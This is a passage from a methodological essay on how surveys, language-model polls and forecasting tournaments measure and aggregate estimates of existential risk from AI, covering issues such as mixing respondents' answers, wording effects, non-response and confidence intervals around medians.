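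This objection succeeds against the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world, because the survey measured disagreement among 42 people and the simulation treated that disagreement as variation in risk across possible worlds. Bates comes close to conceding this by calling the reliance on a survey the weakest part of the argument. Bates maintains that careful expert estimates would give a similar result as long as some of them differed by an order of magnitude, but those would still be differences between people.

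### Answers from different people in one chain

Sampling a probability for each premise separately assumes that learning the right value for one would not change our estimates of the others. That assumption is doubtful even when one author samples from their own ranges. For example, evidence that alignment is easy might lower the probabilities of several of Carlsmith's premises at once.

With a survey, sampling each premise separately also combines different people's answers. A commenter imagined one person who gives 10% to each of six premises and another who gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and about 94%, with a mean of 47%. If each premise is instead drawn at random from either person, the mean is 2.6%, and only two of the 64 possible combinations match what either person believes.

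The same thing happened to a lesser degree in the actual survey. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one probability below 10%, and three of those ten gave more than half of all such answers. In a simulation that draws an answer for each premise separately, roughly 37% of the chains should contain at least one of these low answers, although only 24% of the respondents gave one. When asked about this, Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers together for comparison.

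| | Answers mixed between people | Each person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the totals | 9.65% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the totals | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Mixing the answers lowered the arithmetic mean by 44% and the geometric mean of odds by about 30%. Bates had warned in the essay that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", but argued in the comments that the correlations between premises were modest and that an error of this size was tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. That is a fair defence of the claim that low totals are common, but it doesn't justify mixing the answers, because each person's complete answers were available and multiplying those avoids the problem.

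Even multiplying each respondent's own premise probabilities may misrepresent their views. When asked directly for an overall probability, respondents gave answers with a geometric mean of odds of 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% from those products. Bates compared the 23.2% with 18.7%, the product of the averages, and judged the answers quite consistent, but comparing it with the 2.3% suggests that many respondents' direct answers were well above their products. This could be the multiple stage fallacy, though a few tiny products can also greatly lower a geometric mean. The 1.6% figure is a strange one to call the community's best guess, since Bates acknowledged that almost every respondent had put the overall risk above it.

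A few low answers did have a large effect. When a commenter suggested removing the most extreme 10% of answers to each premise, Bates reran the simulation without the lowest answers, about four per premise, and the geometric mean of odds more than quadrupled, to about 7%. The low answers may be right, but the result depends heavily on who happened to fill in the survey.

### Uncertainty about the chain itself

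A simulation varies the probabilities in a chain of premises but keeps the premises fixed. One commenter multiplied six random numbers between 10% and 90%, and repeated this thousands of times. Such products average about 1.6%, though they use no information about AI. Other commenters repeated the objection that the structure of Carlsmith's chain favours low final probabilities.

Bates replied that people who think the chain has the wrong structure should publish a better one, and that a search of two forums had found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that used it. The reply is reasonable, but a lack of published alternatives doesn't make the existing model more likely to be correct. Bates tested the structure only by merging some premises to leave four, which barely changed the geometric mean of odds. Merging premises can't show the effect of adding routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves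 out.

The relationships between steps can also raise an estimate. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines a model in which catastrophe must get past several layers of protection, and argues that "linear" models of this type have philosophical limitations. Grossi argues that, because of how the layers are related, someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should assign doom a higher probability than it first seems. Wider ranges on the individual premises would not reveal this effect, which comes from how the premises fit together.

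## What do surveys of AI researchers report besides a median?

Most surveys of AI researchers ask directly how probable the outcome is, without asking about the premises. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Almost all the 2023 questions also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so readers can compare many of the answers over time.

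The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, all authors at two conferences. In 2023, Grace and colleagues invited authors from six venues and got 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the researchers sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

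The most quoted result is the 2023 median of 5% for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The surveys also collected many other answers, but the questions covered when advanced AI will arrive in much more detail than how likely it is to end in catastrophe.

### Three points for a date, one for extinction

AI Impacts uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent estimates either the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, or the probability that it will arrive by three fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

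Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points and average the resulting curves. The gamma distribution has two parameters, so a curve may not pass exactly through all three points, but it preserves the main differences between people. Someone who answers 2030, 2035 and 2045 gets a steep curve, and someone who answers 2030, 2060 and 2200 gets a flat one. Each respondent's answers therefore show how unsure they are about the date.

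The extinction questions begin "What probability do you put on" and take one number, so the data don't show how firm anyone's answer is.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts for three dates before AI Impacts did. In 2012 and 2013, they asked for the years in which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of existing (the questionnaire is appended to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025)). They defined HLMI less strictly than AI Impacts, as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then told respondents to assume that such machines will exist at some point and asked about their long-run impact on humanity. AI Impacts later used nearly the same wording for its question about impact.

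It makes sense to ask for three points in a forecast of when HLMI will arrive but only one probability of extinction. HLMI could arrive in any of many years, so a single number can't express the forecast. Extinction either happens or doesn't, so one probability is a complete forecast of whether it will. But the three HLMI points don't include a range around any of them. A respondent who gives 2060 as the 50% date can't add that 2045 or 2090 would seem almost as reasonable. Asking for the probability of extinction by three different dates would have shown when respondents expect the danger, but it would still have produced three point estimates. A respondent's range around their own estimate has to come from a separate question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), for example, asked 241 language models for a 90% interval as well as a probability.

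Once analysts average everyone's curves, even the date forecasts no longer separate each respondent's uncertainty from disagreement among respondents. If every respondent were certain of a different year, the averaged curve could look the same as if they had all given the same broad forecast. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the averaging and curve fitting also require judgment calls. The extinction answers are easier to check because they need no fitted curves.

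### A median that stayed at 5%

The question about long-run impact comes closest to showing how uncertain each respondent is about the outcome. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. About two thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes.

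The journal version of the 2023 paper, published in October 2025, plots 800 randomly selected answers side by side. Each answer is a vertical bar divided among the five outcomes, and the bars run from extremely optimistic to extremely pessimistic. This shows the spread much better than any single average, because readers can see whole answers and how many people gave each kind.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But Grace and colleagues also report declines that the median does not show. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

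The reverse happened with the general extinction question, which asks for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. Its median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, while its mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few respondents change their minds. Across all three versions of the extinction question, about 46.5% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023. Portfolio reports 51% for the fourth survey, so a shift of about one respondent in twenty moved the share past half. The two samples also differed, so part of this shift may not reflect a change of opinion.

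In both years the mean was well above the median because a minority gave high answers. Portfolio reports that 26% of respondents in the fourth survey gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for a December 2024 survey that appears to be the same one, so a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. Hanania's conclusion that the field can't agree on anything is fair for the probability of extinction, but the researchers agree much more about some other matters. In 2023, 70% of them wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

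The 2023 paper's charts of the extinction answers show standard errors instead of quartiles. Standard errors, like confidence intervals, shrink as more people answer. 149 people answered the general question in 2022, compared with 1,321 in 2023.

### Four ways to ask about the worst outcome

In 2023 everyone received the question about long-run impact, along with one of three extinction questions, which the researchers assigned at random.

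| Question in the 2023 survey | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

These shares are the source of the often-repeated finding that between 38% and 51% of researchers give at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In one place, the paper's text describes the extinction shares as "greater than 10%", but that can't be right for the third row, because if 51% had answered above 10%, the median would also have been above 10%. The difference between "at least" and "greater than" could be large because so many researchers gave round numbers.

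In the third row, people asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher answers than people asked about extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the first can't be more probable than the second, because losing control is one way AI advances could cause extinction. On the rounded figures, the gap between 47% and 51% is about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The more specific question may also have made a disaster easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the share from 47% to 41%, which is consistent, since a deadline can't make extinction more probable.

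Grace and colleagues describe the answers to these questions as mostly consistent, which is reasonable for the medians, but the means differ much more. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% in the question with five outcomes and 16.2% in the general extinction question. If anything, the first number should be higher, because the five-outcome question includes extremely bad outcomes other than extinction and assumes that HLMI exists. Some respondents may have counted disempowerment as only "on balance bad" in the first question, or considered catastrophes caused by less advanced AI when answering the second. People also seem likely to give a disaster a lower probability when they have to divide 100% between it and four alternatives.

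Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking researchers for a probability of extinction in this way inherently promotes the idea. It also links the survey to effective altruism, a movement that aims to use resources for the greatest possible benefit and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to that movement, helped pay for the 2023 survey. The comparison partly supports the objection, because the average answer was much higher when extinction was the only outcome offered. But the median was 5% in both formats, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10% even when they could spread their probability over good and neutral outcomes. The wording may well have raised some people's answers, but it doesn't account for all of their concern.

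None of the four versions tests the largest wording effect found on this subject. In the experiment with college graduates, those who had seen example odds of rare events gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those who hadn't. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers, though they suggest that expertise and quantitative training may make it smaller. They also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. That makes it less likely that the high answers come only from people who have never considered small probabilities, but it doesn't show what the same researchers would have answered after seeing a list of rare events. The next survey could include such a list for a random half of its sample at almost no cost.

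Forecast dates vary greatly with the wording of the question. In 2023 the researchers asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans (HLMI), and asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. But the forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. In the fourth survey the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. The question about occupations came after several questions about particular jobs, and only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They count such effects as evidence that even the average answer to a question is not an accurate guide.

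### The people who didn't answer

About 17% of the people contacted responded in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024. These rates are low but not unusual for a large survey of specialists. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. In that analysis, surveys sent to more people tended to have lower response rates, with about 10% expected when more than 20,000 people were invited.

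A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results, objected that many AI researchers aren't worried about the risks and may never have opened the survey. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, which is odds of 47 to 53, or 0.89. If researchers who would give at least 10% were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true odds would be half that, or 0.44, which is a share of about 31%. If they were three times as likely to respond, the true share would be about 23%.

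The standard error of the 47% is only about 1.4 percentage points, but without any assumption about the 85% who did not respond, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7% to 92%.

To reduce self-selection, the researchers paid participants and limited what people could learn about the survey's content before deciding to take part. In 2023, 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and more than 90% of those who saw any given question answered it, so few people can have quit when they reached the question about extinction. Only about 10% said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, which is evidence against the sample being filled with campaigners. Most demographic and professional groups also responded at similar rates, but this check is limited because the researchers could compare groups only on characteristics they knew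 for people who didn't respond, and these didn't include concern about AI.

Katja Grace published AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys' methodology in October 2025, before the fourth survey's results came out. She argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust and credible the surveys are, and accepts that AI Impacts' terse description of the 2022 survey may have contributed. The precautions against non-response bias make a threefold difference in response rates between worried and unworried researchers hard to believe, since most people had little reason to know that the survey would ask about extinction. A smaller difference is quite possible, and no one has measured it.

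The results also depend on who is invited. Portfolio reports that the fourth survey's sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. It isn't clear whether including more of them would raise or lower the extinction figures. In a separate 2019 survey that used the same five outcomes, 524 authors from two of the venues gave a median probability of 2% for extremely bad outcomes, less than half of what AI Impacts found before and after it.

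### What the individual answers allow

Grace and colleagues have posted the anonymised answers and the full set of questions online. In December 2024, AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey, with open-source code.

The 2023 data could partly make up for the missing personal ranges. Every respondent received both the question about long-run impact and one about extinction, so an analyst could compare each person's two answers. If most people gave nearly the same number twice, their estimates would look fairly firm. If many gave 2% to one question and 30% to the other, readers should put little weight on either number. The questions differ too much for this to be a clean test, but it would begin to separate firm estimates from tentative ones.

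## What happens when respondents can answer with a range?

In May 2021, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. The researcher asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people answered, and the medians were 20% for the first question and 30% for the second.

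The researcher plotted each person's pair of answers as a point on a chart, but left out one respondent who had answered 10–50% to the first question and 10–90% to the second, because the chart could show only points. A rectangle with those sides would have covered 32% of all possible pairs of answers. Plotting the midpoints, 30% and 50%, would have produced an ordinary-looking point somewhat above the medians and hidden the respondent's doubt. It is also unclear whether the respondent was fairly sure that the right answers lay inside the ranges or found every number in them equally defensible.

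Other respondents had similar doubts but put them in the comments. Many wrote that their probabilities were unstable or might change if they spent longer on the question. Some gave a second number for a different reading of the question. One person answered 50% to the second question but thought 15% was closer on a narrower reading, and another answered 56% but would have said 38% on a literal reading. The chart shows only the higher number for each of them. The rest is in an anonymised spreadsheet that the researcher published with the results.

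No published survey appears to have asked human experts for a range around their own probability of human extinction from AI. Experts give ranges in some related work, such as structured elicitation for models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and Carlsmith volunteered one in a footnote. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for a single probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Like AI Impacts, the organisers asked for more than one point only about the arrival of advanced AI, requesting the years with a 25% and a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence.

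The spread of the attendees' 50% dates is a poor guide to how uncertain each attendee was, because people with very wide forecasts can still agree closely on the middle date. The middle half of those dates ran only from 2031 to 2036. Daniel Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast, for the more demanding milestone of superintelligence, ran from 2027 at the 10th percentile to 2195 at the 90th.

### Bins and confidence ratings

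A survey can let people answer less precisely by offering bins. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* chose from seven, with boundaries at 5%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%. Respondents can answer quickly, without having to choose between 47% and 52%. But the survey's designers set the width of each bin, so it doesn't show how uncertain a respondent is. Someone who finds anything from 10% to 90% plausible and someone who is sure of 50% would probably both tick 40–60%.

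Bins also remove detail from the low end, where many estimates of extinction risk lie. The lowest bin, "under 5%", covers both one in a million and 4.9%, and the analysis counts both as 2.5%. Some bins share boundaries, so a person whose answer is exactly 20% could tick 5–20% and be counted as 12.5%, or tick 20–40% and be counted as 30%. Many people answer in round numbers, so this probably wasn't rare. The AI researchers' median of 5% is also on a boundary.

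The audience also rated their confidence in their answer from 1 ("pure guess") to 5 ("firm, unchangeable view"). Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, average confidence was 2.72 before the event and 3.02 after it. The event lasted about an hour and consisted of a moderated conversation, audience questions and a talk by Nate Soares, who co-wrote the study. People who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their probabilities the most, by an average of 12 percentage points. Their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points.

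These people were more confident in their answers after an hour of discussion, even though one speaker's case had just shifted those answers easily. They may well have understood the question better by then. But a confidence rating of this kind measures how settled a person feels, which can be very different from how much the next good argument would change their answer.

An earlier survey of specialists used a better-defined confidence scale. In August 2020, its organisers asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to assume that an AI-caused existential catastrophe had occurred, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a catch-all. The 75 who responded also rated their confidence from 0 to 6. A 0 meant that they had picked their answers at random, and a 6 meant that they were as certain as they would be about the probabilities for a fair die. The comparison with a die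 is useful because it distinguishes confidence from likelihood.

The median rating was 2, so most of these specialists had little confidence in their own estimates. They also disagreed widely. For each scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, although the medians for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%. Single probabilities alone could not have shown both the low confidence and the disagreement. But the survey asked which kind of catastrophe was most likely if one occurred, so the ratings don't apply to the probability of a catastrophe occurring at all.

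A rating alone can't be converted into a range, because a 2 out of 6 might correspond to 5–20% for one person and 1–60% for another. Ratings on different scales are also hard to compare. The Harvard audience's average before the event was 43% of the way up its scale, and the specialists' median was a third of the way up theirs, but that doesn't show that the audience was more confident.

### One hundred points over five levels of harm

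In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to spread their probability over outcomes of different severity. The study ran from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers anonymously over several rounds and sees the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Each expert assessed only the risks they knew about from a list of 24, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

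For each risk, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as usual, and once assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. For example, one expert on discrimination by AI systems put 70 points on substantial harm and 30 on severe harm under business as usual, but 60 and 20 with mitigations.

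When respondents assign points to each level of harm, their answers show whether they expect moderate harm with near certainty or think the harm could be anything from trivial to disastrous. A question about only the worst outcome can't distinguish between these views. But respondents still give no range around the points themselves, just as they give none around their dates in AI Impacts' surveys.

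Experts disagreed most about the tails, especially about how many points to put on catastrophic harm. They can disagree this way even when their averages match. Suppose one expert puts 80 points on substantial harm (level 3) and 20 on catastrophic harm (level 5), while another puts 60 on substantial harm and 40 on severe harm (level 4). Both have a mean severity of 3.4, but the first gives catastrophe a probability of 20% and the second gives it zero. In the study, the experts' mean scores clustered around "substantial", which hid disagreements of this kind.

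Saeri and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to a lack of precedents. Experts can partly base estimates of cybercrime losses on existing losses, but there is no historical record of misaligned AI causing mass harm. The scale's definition of its top level may also have added to the disagreement. "Catastrophic" covers more than a million deaths, an existential threat to humanity, financial losses of at least $100 billion and several other harms. An expert picturing an expensive series of cyberattacks could reasonably give this level many more points than one picturing a million deaths.

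Because of the same definition, readers can't use the results as estimates of extinction risk. Under business as usual, the panel's mean probability that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 was 21.5%. Most of that probability could be for outcomes that humanity would survive with its long-term potential intact. The financial threshold for catastrophic harm was also a judgment call. The team raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

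The main results are averages across the panel, with confidence intervals such as 16.9–26.4% around the 21.5%. Neither those intervals nor the averaged distributions show how much the experts disagreed, but analysts can check the individual answers in the study's public data.

### Intervals from 241 language models

The study that did ask for a range around the probability of extinction surveyed language models rather than people. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk of the University of Jena used the exact wording of the general extinction question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. He asked 241 models from 33 developers for a best estimate, and for a lower and upper bound that they were 90% confident contained the probability. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. These settings control how much text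 a model can generate to work through a problem before it answers.

| | Language models | AI researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of best estimates | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The 3.5–15.8% range is the spread of the models' best estimates, not their 90% intervals. A model whose best estimate was 10% could have given much wider or narrower bounds. The researchers' 0–70% is also a spread, and they gave no bounds, so the study can't show whether models or people are less sure of their own answers.

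The models' own bounds changed with the amount of reasoning. Compared with medium reasoning, maximum reasoning raised the upper bound by an average of 2.7 percentage points, and no reasoning lowered it by 1.5 points. The best estimates barely changed, so a survey that collected only those would have missed that more reasoning widened the models' stated uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk.

Newer models differed less from one another. The standard deviation between models was 5.5 points for those released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points for those released on or after that date. But newer models also tended to state more uncertainty, giving higher upper bounds with no clear change in their lower bounds.

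It is hard to judge whether wider intervals are better. An interval around the probability of a single event is even harder to check than the probability itself, because seeing whether the event happens would not show whether the interval contained the right probability.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives some evidence of how firm its answer is, without relying on its self-report. Only about 54% of the variation among single answers came from differences between models and settings. The rest appeared when the same model answered the same prompt again. Kauk averaged the five runs before comparing models with researchers, who had each answered once, so the comparison makes the models look somewhat more uniform than they are. A rough calculation from the 54% suggests that single answers would have had a standard deviation of nearly 6 points instead of 4.6, which is still only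 about a quarter of the researchers' figure.

### Why the models' agreement is weak evidence

A median of 10% from 241 sources with little spread would be much stronger support for 10% if the models had reached their estimates independently. But they learn from overlapping collections of text, which probably include published surveys of experts and perhaps this question with its answers. Developers then train them further, often by similar methods, to give answers that people find acceptable. In 18% of the answers, the explanation mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and other answers may have relied on such sources without mentioning them.

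Averaging many estimates cancels out errors in different directions, but not an error that all the estimates share. Suppose the estimates are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* estimates is then only as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For 241 models, that is fewer than ten independent estimates if the correlation is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5. The correlation for this question is unknown, because measuring the errors would require knowing the right answer.

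There is some evidence that the models do more than repeat a common average. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For an otherwise typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheap end of the price range to 13.2% at the expensive end. Kauk concludes that the results are consistent with capable models starting to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but don't show that this is happening. Price is an imperfect measure of capability, and models at different prices may also differ in their training data and methods. He suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data and checking whether the model still gives a similar answer.

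## What do forecasting tournaments report about disagreement?

Survey respondents usually answer each question once, but participants in a forecasting tournament can spend months on their answers, read other people's arguments and change their minds. If estimates of extinction risk differ mainly because people answer quickly or have never heard the opposing arguments, a tournament should bring the estimates closer together.

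The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. They first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams, and in the later stages superforecasters and experts debated each other. The Institute rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for written explanations that helped other people forecast more accurately.

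### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Organisers normally reward accuracy by comparing a forecaster's probabilities with what happened. For questions about dates after 2030, the Institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing skilled forecasters into two independent groups and paying each forecaster more the closer their estimate is to the other group's median. To explain why this should produce honest work, they imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, without seeing each other's answers. They win a prize only if all three numbers match. A forecaster who makes no effort would write 0, one who does a quick web search would write 100 million, and one who does serious modelling would write 500 million.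 The three could win by all writing 0. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

This argument assumes that people who work hard on a question expect others who do the same to reach the same answer. The assumption fails for extinction from AI, where two groups of serious forecasters ended with very different estimates, so a forecaster who wants the prize has to think about who is in the other group as well as about AI.

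A forecaster also has a reason to ignore evidence that the others probably haven't seen. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in a randomized experiment on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters scored this way were as accurate as forecasters scored against the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates effort, but much weaker evidence that it leads to accurate probabilities of extinction.

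The tournament used a variant of reciprocal scoring in which forecasters gave their own probability and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would answer, as Rose Hadshar explains in a post written with the Institute. Their reciprocal score depended on those predictions, so it gave them little direct reason to adjust their own probability of extinction. Scoring that probability against the outcome wouldn't have worked much better, because survival to 2100 would favour an estimate of 0.4% over one of 3% by a factor of only about 1.03.

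The predictions also show how well people understood the disagreement. The strongest believers in AI risk expected other participants' long-range estimates to be higher than they were.

### An eightfold gap between medians

The Institute asked for the probabilities that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, and that it would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the medians Hadshar reports, with the number of forecasters in brackets.

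| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about eight times for 2100. The gap between the medians, however, grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. Whether the groups disagree more about the near or distant future therefore depends on whether one compares ratios or differences.

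These medians are easy to confuse with others from the same tournament. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, at one point gives 6% and 1% as the two groups' estimates of extinction from AI, but those are the medians for extinction from any cause.

Besides the medians, the Institute published its reasons for choosing them over other averages, summaries of each team's arguments and the individual forecasts. Hadshar also reports medians for the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores. For extinction from AI by 2100, these were 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, so people who were better at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates.

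Giving those lower estimates much more weight would be a mistake. The top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may know one another's views, since they are a fairly small social group and have discussed forecasts together a lot.

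### Why the interval around a median can be narrow

The Institute's report gives 95% confidence intervals for its medians. A short calculation shows which answers determine the width of such an interval.

If 100 forecasters are a random sample from a large population, each has an even chance of giving an answer below the population's median. The number who do behaves like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, which is between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. When it is in that range, the population's median lies between the 40th and 61st answers, ranked from lowest to highest.

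Only the middle 22 answers affect the width of this interval. If they run from 0.3% to 0.5%, so does the interval. It would be the same whether the 39 people below them answered 0.2% or one in a trillion, and whether the 39 above them answered 1% or 99%. Rounding can narrow the interval further, because many of the middle answers may be identical.

With 88 superforecasters, the interval runs roughly from the 35th to the 54th answer in ranked order. With 29 AI experts, it runs from about the 9th to the 21st, which is nearly half the group. The experts' interval could therefore be wider than the superforecasters' even if the level of disagreement within each group were the same.

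The calculation also assumes random sampling, but the Institute chose its experts from hundreds of applicants. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Readers can misread these intervals. One commenter found the intervals for extinction from any cause surprisingly narrow, since the upper bounds were only two to five times the lower ones. Another explained that the intervals described the median, not each forecaster's own uncertainty. The tournament couldn't have shown that uncertainty for extinction, because each forecaster gave a single probability for each date.

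### Individual answers on a logarithmic scale

The Institute plotted individual answers, but in its chart for extinction from AI by 2100, about half of the superforecasters appear as a clump near 0%. An outside analyst later plotted the base-ten logarithm of each answer. On this scale every factor of ten takes up the same space, so one in a million is as far from one in 100,000 as 1% is from 10%.

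The highest answer from a superforecaster was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. The AI experts' answers were higher and less scattered, spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty, apart from two very low outliers. For extinction by 2030, however, even the experts' answers covered about ten orders of magnitude.

Zero has no logarithm, so the analyst had to decide how to treat forecasts of exactly 0%. The charts plot these forecasts at one in a quadrillion, and the quartiles include them, but the standard deviations don't. For the superforecasters' 2100 forecasts, the quartiles are the same whatever tiny number replaces the zeros, because six zeros among 88 answers are too few to reach the lower quartile. Leaving the zeros out of the standard deviation understates how much the group disagreed.

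Another reanalysis pooled all participants, excluded forecasts of zero and converted the rest into annual risks. Converting these back into probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 gives a range of about one in a million to 37% for the middle 90% of forecasts. The pooled estimate also depended on the type of average, since the mean annual risk was about 22 times the geometric mean of odds.

A logarithmic chart shows disagreement that the medians don't show, but it can also make some of that disagreement look more important than it is. Answers of one in a million and one in a billion are three orders of magnitude apart, though people who gave either answer would probably treat the risk as negligible. Answers of 1% and 40% are less than two orders of magnitude apart but could justify very different policies.

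Very small probabilities may also reflect how people choose numbers more than what they believe. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very improbable events. The Institute ran the wording experiment with college graduates but not with the tournament's forecasters. An Institute employee, commenting personally, expected a smaller effect on the forecasters, partly because the experts mostly had views already. That seems likely, but even a hundredfold effect would be larger than the gap between the groups' medians for 2100.

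### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

The debates in the tournament may have been too superficial to change minds. In an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, the superforecaster Peter McCluskey complained that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He wanted to focus on a few points, such as how suddenly AI would become superhuman. He also found that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough at why he disagreed. Another participant recalled that the two groups met only after months of work, when people were putting in less effort.

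In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up solely on AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

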